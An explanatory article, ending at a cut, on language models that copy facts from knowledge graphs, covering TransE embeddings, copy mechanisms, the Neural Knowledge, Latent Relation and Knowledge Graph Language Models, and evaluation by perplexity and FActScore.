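# Language models that copy facts from a knowledge graph: how they work and how reliable they are

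## Language models, knowledge graphs and copying

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Most language models generate everything they write, including names, dates and quantities, from numerical weights adjusted during training. A smaller family of models can also copy values into a sentence at certain points from a knowledge graph, a database of separate facts about people, places and things. Researchers built the first such models in 2016 and were still proposing new designs in 2026. They hope that a copied birth date will be right more often than one generated from the weights, and that people will be able to correct a fact by editing the database instead of training the model again.

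### Recalling a fact from weights

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This probability is written p(x_t | x_<t), where x_t is the token at position t and x_<t is everything before it. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. During training, the model processes a large body of text, and each step adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. This procedure does not store facts separately. If a model completes "Super Mario Land was published by" with "Nintendo", it does so because similar wordings in the training text changed the weights. The facts a model can recall this way make up its parametric memory. A closed-book test checks this recall without a search engine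 or documents.

Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so a model can get them right in sentences that its training text never contained, but birthdays follow no such pattern. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this difference to derive a lower bound on a model's error rate. They first show that producing valid statements is at least as hard as sorting valid statements from invalid ones. Roughly, a model's error rate in writing is at least twice its error rate in sorting. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, and if the training text never gave the right one, the model has no way to tell which it is. So after the first stage of training, on raw text, the rate of false statements about such facts should be at least the share of them that occurred exactly once in that text. If a fifth of the birthdays occurred exactly once, the model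 should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

The bound assumes training text without mistakes, so models trained on real text should make more errors. A model can avoid the bound by answering "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks score a lucky guess higher than no answer. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, and in three attempts it gave three different wrong dates.

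Rare names are also a problem, because a language model often gives a higher probability to a common word of the right kind. *Barack's Wife Hillary* (2019), which introduced the Knowledge Graph Language Model, reports that a strong model of the time gave "PlayStation" a higher probability than "Game Boy" as the console for Super Mario Land, even though its training text contained the exact sentence with "Game Boy".

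That was a small model, and size has helped a good deal, though less with recall than one might expect. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, separating facts a model has encoded from facts it knows, which ordinary tests do not distinguish. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four questions about it, two asking for the object and two asking for the subject. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Of the encoded facts, it could directly recall 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Letting it reason before answering cut that gap from about 21 points to 12.5.

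So rare facts are usually stored in the weights but are hard to retrieve. A fact fails the test if the model gets a single reverse-direction question wrong, so the 63.3% score is lower than it would be on plain questions. However, even the facts on an obscure Wikipedia page are fairly prominent compared with most facts.

Numbers also get less accurate as the subject gets more obscure. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (Braslavski, Iarosh et al., 2026) compared river lengths in GPT-5's descriptions with those in Wikidata. The root-mean-square error was 51 km for the most-viewed rivers and 99 km for the least-viewed, even though the obscure rivers are generally shorter. A model's weights can also hold only a limited number of facts, and this limit affects small models most.

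### Triples, aliases and values

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple: a subject, a relation and an object. The fact about the game's publisher looks like this:

(Super Mario Land, publisher, Nintendo)

Super Mario Land and Nintendo are entities, meaning things with their own entry in the graph, and "publisher" is the labelled link from the first to the second. Nintendo can also appear in other triples, for instance as the manufacturer of the Game Boy, and these shared entities make the collection a graph rather than just a list. Two graphs that come up repeatedly in this field are Wikidata, the volunteer-edited companion to Wikipedia, and YAGO, a general encyclopedic graph from academic research.

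In practice, the object of a triple can be a literal value, such as a number or a date, rather than an entity. For example, Wikidata gives 21 April 1989 as the publication date of Super Mario Land. An encyclopedia sentence will often give only "1989", so a system that copies the date has to handle the various ways of writing it.

Entities raise a similar problem. Wikidata identifies Super Mario Land as Q647249, which is unsuitable for readable text. The graph therefore also stores aliases, the words people use to refer to an entity, and a copying model takes its words from those. Several entities can share an alias. For example, Braslavski and colleagues counted eight Colorado Rivers on English Wikipedia. Entity linking is the task of deciding which entry a stretch of text refers to, and a mistake at that step gives the model facts about the wrong entity.

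Some relations have several values. A game usually has one first publication date, but Elvis Presley won many awards, and each gets its own triple with the same subject and relation, so the query (Elvis Presley, award, ?) returns a set. *Barack's Wife Hillary* chooses one of the values at random, as does *KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026), a system that teaches an existing model to query a graph. Any of the values can complete "Elvis Presley won the ...", but if the sentence has already mentioned a year, a random choice may well be wrong.

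### Graphs as vectors

A neural network works with lists of numbers, so a model that chooses among entities needs each entity and relation as such a list, called an embedding or vector. The best-known method of making embeddings for graphs is TransE, which Bordes, Usunier and colleagues presented in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*. It is based on the idea that adding the relation's vector to the subject's vector should give a point near the object's vector.

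v(Super Mario Land) + v(publisher) ≈ v(Nintendo)

To find vectors that behave this way, the training procedure takes a true triple and makes a false one by swapping its subject or its object for a random entity. It measures for each triple the distance d between the sum on the left and the object on the right, and then computes the loss

max(0, γ + d(true triple) − d(false triple))

where γ is a fixed margin. The loss is zero once the false triple misses by at least γ more than the true one. Until then, each step moves the vectors to reduce it. The procedure also holds every entity vector at length 1, because otherwise it could lower the loss just by making the vectors longer.

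TransE is weak when one subject has many objects, because adding the subject and relation vectors gives a single point. If Elvis Presley has a dozen awards, all dozen award vectors have to lie near that point, however different the awards are. Bordes and colleagues measured the effect on an extract of Freebase, an older general-purpose graph, by checking how often the right object was among the ten nearest candidates. It was there 66.7% of the time for relations where many subjects share one object, but only 19.7% of the time where one subject has many objects. *A Survey of Knowledge Graph Embedding and Their Applications* (2021) states that TransE also fails on many-to-many relations. That seems too strong, because in Bordes and colleagues' test it reached 50.0% on those, better than the 43.7% for one-to-one relations.

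Even where the method works, it only ranks guesses. For the birthplace of the rapper Lil Wayne, the nearest candidates were New Orleans, Atlanta, Austin and St. Louis, in that order. All four are American cities, but only New Orleans is correct. Vectors are therefore useful for guiding a choice but poor as a record of facts. The Knowledge Graph Language Model, for example, uses TransE vectors to score known entities and their relations, but then takes the value from the stored triple.

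### How copying works

The copying mechanism came from elsewhere, chiefly from work on translation and summaries. See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, wanted a model that could summarise news articles without garbling the details, and they gave it two ways of producing each word. It could generate the word from its general vocabulary or copy one from the article. In the notation of *To Point or Not to Point* (2021), lightly adapted, the probability of a word w is

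p(w) = p(generate) · p_vocab(w) + p(copy) · p_copy(w)

The two weights add up to 1, and the model recomputes them at every step. The first distribution, p_vocab, covers the ordinary vocabulary. The second, p_copy, covers only the words available for copying. These are the words of the article in a summariser, and the tokens of a value or its aliases in a model attached to a graph.

As an invented example, suppose a sentence has reached "published by" and p(copy) is 0.8. The general vocabulary gives "Nintendo" a probability of 0.05 and "Sega" 0.04. The copy distribution gives "Nintendo" 0.9 and "Sega" 0, since the stored value does not contain "Sega". The final probability is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.73 for "Nintendo" and 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.008 for "Sega". A word missing from the vocabulary has p_vocab = 0 but can still be the most probable word because of the second term. This mattered a great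 deal when vocabularies were limited to 50,000 words.

Copying visibly improved the summaries. In summarizing an article about the Nigerian president Muhammadu Buhari, the version without copying wrote a placeholder for his name, which was not in the vocabulary. It also replaced the rare word "thwart" with "destabilize", so in its summary his administration was confident of destabilizing Nigeria's economy. The version with copying got both the name and the verb right.

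In the article, Buhari plans to fight corruption in Nigeria generally and separately promises to give attention to violence in the northeast. The copying version also merged these into a plan to fight corruption in the northeast, a combination that does not appear in the article. See and colleagues counted the summary as accurate.

Copying a token guarantees only that the token appears in the source. Because the formula adds the two probabilities together, it does not show which route produced a word. With later designs that insert an explicit query into the text, a reader can check every span that came from the graph against a specific triple, as Crespin and colleagues note. This check traces the value to its source but does not establish that the sentence around it is true.

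### What has to hold for the sentence to be true

For a sentence with a copied value to be true on the graph's authority, three things have to hold.

A model can copy a value only if the graph contains it. Coverage, the share of needed facts that a graph contains, varies a lot between subjects. Braslavski and colleagues found that 38.9% of the natural disasters in Wikidata that have an English Wikipedia page had no location recorded. Most of these were hurricanes, which form at sea and cross large areas. A model writing about one of these disasters must either leave the location out or rely on parametric memory.

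The value also has to belong to the subject and relation that the sentence expresses. The Buhari summary failed this condition, and using a graph does not prevent such errors. *Barack's Wife Hillary* reports that its model continued "St. Louis is a city in the state of" with "Oldham", and "Richard Nixon was born on" with "20", though Nixon's birthday was 9 January. The paper attributes such mistakes to linking to the wrong fact. The condition is harder to meet when a relation has several values, because a value can correctly answer the query and still not be the one the sentence needs.

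Finally, the graph has to be correct. In September 2025, Wikidata listed the length of the Chicago River as 1.6 miles, while Wikipedia listed it as 156 miles. A model that looked up the correct river and relation and copied the value accurately would have written a false sentence. Most experiments on copying would miss this error because they test only whether the graph supports a sentence, not whether the sentence is true.

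### Two measures

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text that somebody else wrote. For a text of N tokens it is

exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(x_t | x_<t) )

and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Being able to look up a date lowers perplexity, because the model gives the right digits a higher probability. But the measure counts every token alike, including all the ordinary words, and in the Wikipedia text behind *Barack's Wife Hillary* only a little more than a tenth of tokens refer to something in the graph. Good perplexity is compatible with a wrong date.

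*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) evaluates text that a model writes by itself. It breaks the text into short claims with one piece of information each, checks every claim against a chosen source such as Wikipedia, and reports the share that the source supports. A biography with 30 claims, 21 of them supported by Wikipedia, scores 70%. The model's score is the average over all the prompts it answered. Every claim has equal weight, so a correct nationality offsets a wrong date of death. Refusals don't count (ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the prompts in 2023), so a model that writes little and cautiously can score well. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source reimplementation, uses the same definition.

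The choice of source affects the result. Braslavski and colleagues scored GPT-5 this way against each entity's own Wikipedia page. Between the most and least popular groups, the supported share fell from 74% to 50% for rivers, from 88% to 63% for natural disasters and from 77% to 63% for car models. When they added pages from a Wikipedia search to the evidence, the three gaps shrank from 24, 25 and 14 points to 13, 14 and 8. Most of the change came from lower scores for the popular entities, whose own pages had already given the checker enough evidence.

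## Choosing between a word and a fact: the first models

Language models in 2016 had limited vocabularies because every extra word made each prediction slower. Many names and years were left out, and the models wrote a placeholder meaning "unknown word" instead. *A Neural Knowledge Language Model* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a sentence about Kanye West in which placeholders replace the names of his wife and album and the album's release date. The paper's model copies such words from a knowledge graph, one word at a time. *Latent Relation Language Models* (Hayashi, Hu and colleagues, 2019) changed the design so that the model copies a whole name at once.

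### From a fact to a word

The Neural Knowledge Language Model writes about one topic at a time, and somebody has to supply the topic. It loads all the facts that have this topic as their subject. Ahn and colleagues' example is Fred Rogers, the American television presenter, with three facts:

(Fred Rogers, place of birth, Latrobe Pennsylvania)
(Fred Rogers, year of birth, 1928)
(Fred Rogers, topic itself, Fred Rogers)

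The last of these is artificial and lets the model copy the topic's own name. Another entry, called "not a fact", covers ordinary words such as "was". The model has to produce the sentence "Rogers was born in Latrobe, Pennsylvania in 1928".

The model keeps track of the text with an LSTM, a neural network that takes in one word at a time and updates a list of numbers, h_t, after each. At each step, the LSTM takes in the previous word and the fact chosen for that word. The model then makes three decisions to produce the next word.

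The model begins by choosing a fact. A small network takes h_t and the average of the topic's fact vectors and computes a key k, which is a vector of the same length as the fact vectors. Each fact a gets the probability

P(a) = exp(k · v(a)) / Σ exp(k · v(a′))

where the sum runs over all the topic's facts. The vector v(a) consists of the TransE vectors for the relation and the object, one after the other. A fact scores highly if its vector points in roughly the same direction as the key, and the model takes the fact with the highest score.

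The next step is to decide whether to copy. Another small network turns h_t and the chosen fact into a number s, and the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts s into a probability. If the probability is above 0.5, the model copies. Otherwise it takes the most probable word from its general vocabulary, and the chosen fact can still influence which word that is.

If the model copies, it also has to choose a position within the value. In "Latrobe Pennsylvania", "Latrobe" is at position 0 and "Pennsylvania" is at position 1. After "born in", a model that works as intended selects the place of birth and copies "Latrobe" from position 0. It then makes all three decisions again, selecting the same fact and copying "Pennsylvania" from position 1. The next word, "in", comes from the vocabulary, and "1928" comes from the year of birth.

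Choosing by position helps because many names are so rare that the model has no useful vector for the words in them. It can learn vectors for positions, since every value has a position 0 and most names are copied from the first word to the last. The model also has only about 20 positions to choose from, compared with thousands of words in the vocabulary.

Ahn and colleagues show these choices for a sentence about the actor Rory Calhoun. The model first selected "not a fact" and took "was an american" or similar wording from the vocabulary. It then gave high probabilities to the professions screenwriter, actor and film producer, and copied "Actor". Later it copied "Los Angeles" from the place of birth. For the next word it still selected the place of birth, but the copy probability had dropped below 0.5, so it took "california" from the vocabulary.

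This model chooses one fact and one source for each word, so if it chooses the wrong fact, the right word may no longer be available to copy. The summariser of See and colleagues is less strict because it adds up the probabilities from generating and copying.

### Labels from string matching

Ordinary text does not indicate which words came from which fact, so Ahn and colleagues produced the labels automatically. If a word in the text also appeared in the value of one of the topic's facts, they labelled it as copied from that fact. They added synonyms and aliases from Freebase and from WordNet, a database of English words. Training then raises the joint probability of the word w, the fact a and the copy decision z:

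P(w, a, z | h) = P(w | a, z, h) · P(a | h) · P(z | h)

String matching produces many labels with little effort, but some are wrong. Hayashi and colleagues point out that New York City has the alias "New York", which also matches the state and part of "New York City Council". These labels carry no measure of confidence, so the model learns false matches as firmly as true ones.

The resulting dataset, WikiFacts, pairs the opening paragraphs of about 10,000 Wikipedia articles on film actors with facts from Freebase. Each topic has 79 facts on average, and the value in a fact averages just over two words. Freebase was missing many facts, so Ahn and colleagues also added the entities that each Wikipedia article linked to and gave them the relation "unknown".

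These extra entities make the test easier than real writing, because they come from the article that the model has to predict. Hayashi and colleagues removed them from their main experiments because an article's links aren't available before it is written. When they put the entities back, the perplexity of their own version of Ahn and colleagues' model fell from 90.4 to 57.1. The 2016 scores are therefore probably quite a bit better than the model would achieve on a new article.

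Supplying the topic in advance also helps, because the model chooses among a few dozen facts about the right person and doesn't have to work out which Fred Rogers the text is about. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that needing the topic in advance is a limitation and suggest that a later model should find it by itself. Every fact also starts from the topic, so a model writing about Rogers could copy his wife's name but not her birthplace.

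### Why predicting "unknown" scores well

Ordinary perplexity is misleading for models with a limited vocabulary. All words outside the vocabulary are replaced by the same placeholder, and the model is scored on the probability it gives the placeholder, not the actual word. WikiFacts contains about 78,000 different words, so a vocabulary of 10,000 leaves about 68,000 to be replaced. Suppose the next word is "Latrobe", which is not in the vocabulary, and the model gives the placeholder a probability of 0.9. The perplexity calculation uses 0.9, as though the model had given that probability to "Latrobe" itself. A text made up entirely of such words would have a perplexity of 1/0.9, or about 1.1, which is close to the perfect score of 1, even though the model would output only placeholders.

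Unknown-penalised perplexity corrects for this by dividing the placeholder's probability among all the words it could stand for:

P_penalised(unknown) = P(unknown) / (number of words in the corpus but not in the vocabulary)

In the example this gives 0.9/68,000, or about 0.000013. The rest of the perplexity formula stays the same. Ahn and colleagues presented the measure as new, though *Barack's Wife Hillary* and Hayashi and colleagues both trace it to a 1994 article by Joerg Ueberla.

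Changing the vocabulary size shows the effect. Ahn and colleagues' plain language model had a test perplexity of 86.4 with a vocabulary of 40,000 words and 27.5 with 5,000, so it seemed three times better with the smaller vocabulary. The penalised scores were almost the same, at 116.9 and 118.3.

Ahn and colleagues then switched off parts of their model to see which ones mattered. These are the test results with a vocabulary of 10,000 words:

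| Version | Perplexity | Unknown-penalised perplexity | Placeholders predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 39.4 | 107.0 | 23,247 |
| Full model | 28.0 | 48.7 | 12,523 |
| Facts but no copying | 38.3 | 102.1 | 29,756 |
| No facts and no copying | 40.3 | 107.4 | 32,671 |
| Random vectors instead of TransE | 49.3 | 85.8 | 13,903 |

Almost all the improvement comes from copying. The fact vectors alone lower the penalised score only from 107.4 to 102.1, while adding copying lowers it to 48.7. The vectors alone probably do so little because a model can identify the right birthplace and still be unable to write its name. The TransE vectors do help the model choose the fact. With random vectors, its ordinary perplexity was worse than the plain language model's, although its penalised score was still better.

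The comparison is somewhat unfair to the plain model, which has no access to the names. Ahn and colleagues therefore calculated another version of the score, which divides the placeholder's probability only among the words in the topic's own facts, as if the plain model had the list of names and picked from it at random. On this version the plain model scored 58.4 and the full model 34.6. The plain model's score is 1.7 times the full model's, down from 2.2 times on the first version, so part of the full model's original advantage comes from having a short list. The remaining difference is still large, especially as the calculation favours the plain model by assuming that the missing word is always on the list.

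The generated text also improved. For the musician Adam Gontier, the plain model wrote about a role in a television series and put placeholders where the names should be, while the copying model correctly named his band, Three Days Grace. The copying model could also use an edited fact without further training, though it sometimes copied the wrong fact when the right one was missing. It still predicted more than 12,000 placeholders over the test set.

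### Copying whole phrases

Hayashi and colleagues' Latent Relation Language Model also generates text about a given topic and uses only the facts that start from it. But it divides the text into spans instead of treating every word separately. A span is either a single word from the vocabulary or a complete alias of something connected to the topic. For the topic Barack Obama, the relation "occupation" leads to the entity "politician", which also has the alias "political figure".

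At the start of each span, the model chooses between the vocabulary and the graph. If it chooses the graph, it selects a relation and its object, then picks one of the object's aliases and writes it out in full. A separate small model spells out, letter by letter, any word that is neither in the vocabulary nor copied from the graph, so no placeholder for unknown words is needed. The perplexity includes the probability of the spelling.

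Training still begins with string matching, but only to find phrases that the model could have copied. The matches may overlap, and none of them counts as the correct answer. The source of each phrase is a latent variable, meaning that the training text does not reveal it. To get the probability of the text, the model adds up every possible way of producing it:

P(text) = Σ P(text, route)

where a route is one complete division of the text into spans, with a source for each. If an article has 20 phrases that can each come from two sources, there are more than a million routes. Listing them all would be impractical, but many routes share their first part, and the forward-backward algorithm makes use of this. Let α_i be the total probability of all the ways to produce the first i tokens, with α_0 = 1. Then

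α_i = Σ α_(ℓ−1) · P(span from ℓ to i, source, relation | x_<ℓ)

The sum covers every span from either source that ends at token i, and ℓ is the position where that span starts. (The paper prints the earlier term as α_ℓ, but by its own definition it has to be α_(ℓ−1).) The last α is the probability of the whole text.

Obama's date of birth, which appears in the published version of the paper by Hayashi, Hu and colleagues (2020), is a convenient example. After "born", the text continues "August 4 , 1961", which is four tokens counting the comma. The model can copy the date or write it one token at a time. The probabilities here are invented.

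To copy the date, the model has to choose the graph (0.5), the relation "date of birth" (0.4) and this way of writing the date (0.9), which gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. To write it token by token, it has to choose the vocabulary (0.5) and then "August" (0.4), which gives 0.2. Let the other three tokens have probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, with the choice of the vocabulary already included. Counting from just after "born", the recursion gives

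α_1 = 0.2
α_2 = 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02
α_3 = 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018
α_4 = 0.018 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.18 = 0.1818

The two terms in the last line correspond to the two ways of producing the date. The copied span starts right after "born", so its term continues from α_0, while the term for generating the final "1961" from the vocabulary continues from α_3. Copying accounts for 0.18 of the 0.1818 total, or 99%.

That share also determines what the model learns. A second pass, from the end of the text to the start, calculates how probable the rest of the text is after each span. Together the two passes give the share of every possible span, and training strengthens each span in proportion to its share. In the example, nearly all the adjustment goes to copying. If the string match had been false, the model could have given copying a low probability, and the match would have had little effect.

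Hayashi and colleagues took this method from *Latent Predictor Networks for Code Generation* (Ling, Grefenstette and colleagues, 2016), which used it to write program code for trading cards. For a card called Tirion Fordring, the model can either copy each part of the name from the card or spell it out one character at a time. The numbers after the name, 8, 6 and 6, can also come from different fields of the card, so there are 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 ways to finish the line. Ling and colleagues note that once the model copies names well, the part that spells out characters can devote less capacity to names and more to programming keywords.

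The algorithm works because the network's state depends only on the text so far, not on how that text was produced. It would not work with Ahn and colleagues' design, which feeds the previously chosen fact back into the LSTM. Two ways of producing the same words can then leave the network in different states, so the model has to calculate their continuations separately.

The shares also help identify which fact a phrase expresses. In the article on Madonna's song "Sorry", her name appears first in a description of the song as hers and later in a sentence about who wrote and produced it. For the first mention, the model gave "performer" a share of 97%. For the second, it gave "lyrics by" 77% and "performer" 15%. It attributed the phrase "the United States" almost entirely to the vocabulary, whereas string matching would have marked it as a copied fact because "United States" was available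 to copy as the song's country of origin.

### How much the graph helped

To test the model beyond film actors, Hayashi and colleagues matched 27,685 Wikipedia training articles on many subjects to Wikidata. They made one dataset of full articles, WikiText-F, and another of only the opening sections, WikiText-S. They also used WikiFacts without the extra linked entities. For comparison, they rebuilt Ahn and colleagues' model and added the ability to choose among aliases. The test perplexities below are for versions built on Transformer-XL, a stronger network than the LSTM.

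| Dataset | No graph | Neural Knowledge Language Model | Latent Relation Language Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiFacts | 162.65 | 92.92 | 76.46 |
| WikiText-S | 52.96 | 52.51 | 44.98 |
| WikiText-F | 33.01 | 35.27 | 32.20 |

The newer model has the best score on all three datasets. The older one does well on film actors, makes almost no difference on the opening sections and is worse than no graph on full articles. With unknown-penalised perplexity, it is slightly worse than no graph on the opening sections too, at 49.92 against 49.62. Wrongly chosen facts can evidently worsen predictions more than correctly chosen ones improve them, at least when the underlying network is already strong. With LSTMs, the older model beat the one without a graph on all three datasets.

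For full articles, though, even the newer model improves perplexity by only about 2%. One likely reason is that the facts cover little of the text. WikiFacts has about six mentions of known facts per 100 tokens, WikiText-S has nearly four and WikiText-F has only two. The opening of an article gives dates, places and occupations, which graphs typically contain, while later sections discuss events and other people that have no direct link to the topic. The graph also helped the stronger network less, lowering perplexity on the opening sections by 15% with Transformer-XL, compared with 36% with an LSTM.

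Hayashi and colleagues also grouped the WikiFacts articles by how many relations were available for each topic, and found that their model's advantage over the older model grew with that number. They suggest that summing over sources helps their model distinguish between many candidates, while the older model has more trouble finding the right one.

### Broken names

Perplexity doesn't show whether the names in generated text are intact, so Hayashi and colleagues also had the models write 10 samples for each of 10 articles. They counted full mentions, which reproduce a complete alias, and partial mentions, which contain only part of one. They then judged by hand whether each full mention made sense in its sentence. The averages per sample were:

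| Model | Partial | Full | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Knowledge Language Model | 16.9 | 7.81 | 6.37 | 1.44 |
| Latent Relation Language Model | none | 6.32 | 5.63 | 0.69 |
| Human-written article | none | 9.00 | 9.00 | 0.00 |

The older model produced more than two partial mentions for every full one. It often switched to another entity halfway through a name, stopped too early or repeated the same entity. To copy "Three Days Grace", it has to choose the right fact, the copy option and the right position for each word, and then stop. If it got all three choices right for 95% of words, and the errors were independent, it would copy all three words only 86% of the time. The model also has no information about the length of the name, so it may stop after "Three Days" or try to copy a fourth word.

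The newer model makes the decision once and then inserts the alias as a unit, so it can't leave a copied name half finished. The design guarantees this regardless of how well the model has learned. The model can still pick the wrong alias or fact. About 11% of its mentions (0.69 of 6.32) were invalid, compared with 18% of the full mentions in the older model. Sometimes it got the whole theme wrong and wrote about a television episode when the topic was a song. A valid mention is only one that suited its sentence, and the annotation was quick, so these figures are weak evidence of how many statements were true.

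Copying whole spans makes a model less flexible. The older model can in principle take just the surname from a full name, or reorder its parts, because it chooses each position separately. The newer model can copy only aliases listed in the graph. Wikidata provided about three forms per entity, but WikiFacts has only one, so there the model has to get a shorter form from the vocabulary. The newer model also wrote fewer valid mentions overall than the older one, 5.63 against 6.37.

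Current language models can reproduce a name from their input without a special mechanism, but they do it token by token, and some of the old weaknesses remain. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-8B, an open model, copies names of one or two tokens from a prompt mostly with two groups of layers in the second half of the network. They also blocked the surrounding words in the prompt from drawing information from the name, while the position that produces the answer could still access it. In almost half the cases, the model gave another form of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell" or "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien". These answers identified the right person but did not match the exact string, which is a milder error than a broken name but would matter for a system that is supposed to reproduce a stored value.

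Longer passages are harder to copy. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked three open models with 4 to 8 billion weights to reproduce random strings and passages from contracts, scientific articles and code. The outputs matched exactly 52% of the time. Fine-tuning on the task raised the average exact-match rate to 91%. The models changed a character in the middle, such as "IPv" to "Ipv" in a random key, stopped too soon, or ran past the end. Names are much shorter than these passages, so the error rate for names should be far lower.

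Zhang and colleagues also tried a mechanism that learns to copy whole spans, but it did worse than the unaided models, with 32% exact matches. They attribute this to trouble finding where the requested passage begins and ends in a long document. A model that copies from a knowledge graph avoids this problem because the graph stores each alias as a separate string.

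## How the Knowledge Graph Language Model chooses a new entity or a known fact

The Knowledge Graph Language Model, from *Barack's Wife Hillary*, picks entities from the graph as it writes, without being given a topic. Once it has mentioned an entity, it can also copy that entity's facts. For example, a text that opens with Super Mario Land can go on to mention Nintendo, then state facts about Nintendo that are unrelated to the game. The models of Ahn and colleagues and of Hayashi and colleagues both need somebody to supply a topic, and they can copy only facts that start from it.

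### Tracking entities without a graph

The idea of tracking entities comes from EntityNLM, a language model without a knowledge graph. Ji, Tan and colleagues designed it to recognise when different phrases refer to the same thing (*Dynamic Entity Representations in Neural Language Models*, 2017). In their example, John wants to go to a coffee shop, and the next sentence uses "he" for John and "it" for the shop.

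Before each word, EntityNLM decides whether the word belongs to a mention of an entity. If it does, the model picks the entity from a numbered list of those mentioned so far, plus one extra number for a new entity. It then picks the length of the mention, up to 25 words. For "the coffee shop" the length is 3, and the model counts down from 3 to 1, staying with the same entity until the mention ends.

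Each entity has a vector that changes as the text goes on. A new entity starts with a vector close to a learned average. After each word of a mention, the model mixes the LSTM's current state h_t into the vector:

new vector = δ · old vector + (1 − δ) · h_t

The model recomputes the weight δ, a number between 0 and 1, each time and rescales the resulting vector to length 1. John's vector therefore contains information from the sentences that mention him. This improved prediction only slightly, as EntityNLM had a perplexity of 131.6 on a standard test collection, compared with 134.8 for an LSTM without entity tracking.

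EntityNLM can link "he" to John, but it does not store John's date of birth. The Knowledge Graph Language Model also chooses between known and new entities, but it uses Wikidata entries instead of EntityNLM's numbered list. It represents entities with TransE vectors, which are computed in advance and stay fixed during generation. Information in the text about an entity affects only the LSTM's state.

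### From mention type to token

The model maintains a local graph, which consists of the entities already mentioned in the text and all the facts that start from them. At the beginning of a text the local graph is empty. For each token, the model goes through these steps:

1. It picks a mention type. The type is "none" for an ordinary word, "related" for an entity that appears anywhere in the local graph, and "new" for an entity outside it.
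2. If the type is "new", it picks an entity from the whole graph.
3. If the type is "related", it picks a parent, meaning an entity that the text has already mentioned. It then picks one of the parent's relations and a value of that relation.
4. It writes a token. An ordinary word comes from the general vocabulary. A token for an entity can come either from the vocabulary or from the entity's aliases.
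5. If the text had not mentioned the entity before, the model adds the entity and its facts to the local graph.

An entity can be "related" even if the text has never named it. When the sentence about Super Mario Land reaches "published by", Nintendo has not yet appeared, but the local graph already contains it as the value of the game's "publisher" relation, so its first mention is "related". The type "new" is for entities that no available fact connects to anything in the text so far, including the first entity of every text.

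To handle repeated mentions, each entity has an artificial relation called "reflexive" that leads back to itself. Logan, Gardner and Singh (2020), in *On Importance Sampling-Based Evaluation of Latent Language Models*, give an example about the basketball player Kawhi Leonard joining the L.A. Clippers. His name at the start is labelled "new". The team's name is labelled "related", through the fact that he plays for it. The next sentence begins with "He", which is also "related", with Leonard as the parent and "reflexive" as the relation.

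Because the local graph grows, the model can follow several facts in a row. It can go from Super Mario Land to the Game Boy, the console Nintendo published the game for, and then to "handheld game console". Unlike Ahn and colleagues' model, it could also copy the birthplace of Fred Rogers's wife once it had mentioned her.

The model never removes anything from the local graph, though. Training articles average about 205 mentions, so a great many parents may be possible towards the end of a long article. Choosing the wrong new entity also has lasting effects. If the model picks the wrong one of the eight Colorado Rivers, it adds that river's facts to the local graph, and any length it copies later will probably belong to the wrong river.

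### Scoring the choices

The model reads the text with an LSTM and splits the resulting list of numbers, h_t, into three parts:

h_t = [h_x ; h_p ; h_r]

It uses h_x for predicting words and mention types, h_p for parents and h_r for relations. Each choice involves a softmax, which turns a set of scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The mention type comes from

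p(type) = softmax(W_type · h_x) over new, related and none

where W_type is a learned matrix. The other choices compare parts of h_t with the TransE vectors v:

p(new entity e) = softmax(v(e) · (h_p + h_r)) over all entities
p(parent p) = softmax(v(p) · h_p) over the entities mentioned so far
p(relation r, given p) = softmax(v(r) · h_r) over the relations of p

The parent and relation together determine the value, apart from a random choice when there are several.

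The sum h_p + h_r in the formula for new entities imitates TransE. If h_p points towards Super Mario Land and h_r towards "publisher", their sum should point towards Nintendo. This could help when the graph lacks a fact, because the model can't reach the missing value through a relation but might still find the right entity by searching the whole graph.

For a related entity, the model chooses a fact by its relation, without using the value's vector. For example, it picks "publication date" without considering which date is stored there. Ahn and colleagues' model instead scored each fact by its relation and object together. Choosing by relation suits dates because this model saves memory by giving all dates a single vector, and it does the same for quantities. The vectors can't distinguish 1989 from 1961, so a relation is the only reliable way to get the right year from the graph.

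The model then has to turn its choice into a token. If the type is "none", it works like any other language model:

p(word) = softmax(W_h · h_x + b)

where W_h and b are learned. If there is an entity e to write, the model first combines h_x with the entity's vector:

h′_x = W_proj · [h_x ; v(e)]

It uses h′_x in place of h_x to score the general vocabulary. A second LSTM reads each alias of the entity and produces a vector a_j for each token in it. The probability of copying that token is proportional to

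exp( σ(h′_x · W_copy) · a_j )

where W_proj and W_copy are learned matrices and σ is a fixed non-linear function.

The model chooses between ordinary words and alias tokens using a single probability distribution, with no separate switch for copying. It needs to be able to use ordinary words for an entity because of pronouns. "He" is not an alias of Kawhi Leonard, so it has to come from the vocabulary even when it refers to him. The disadvantage is that the model can choose the right entity and still write a wrong word for it.

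### The probability of "Nintendo"

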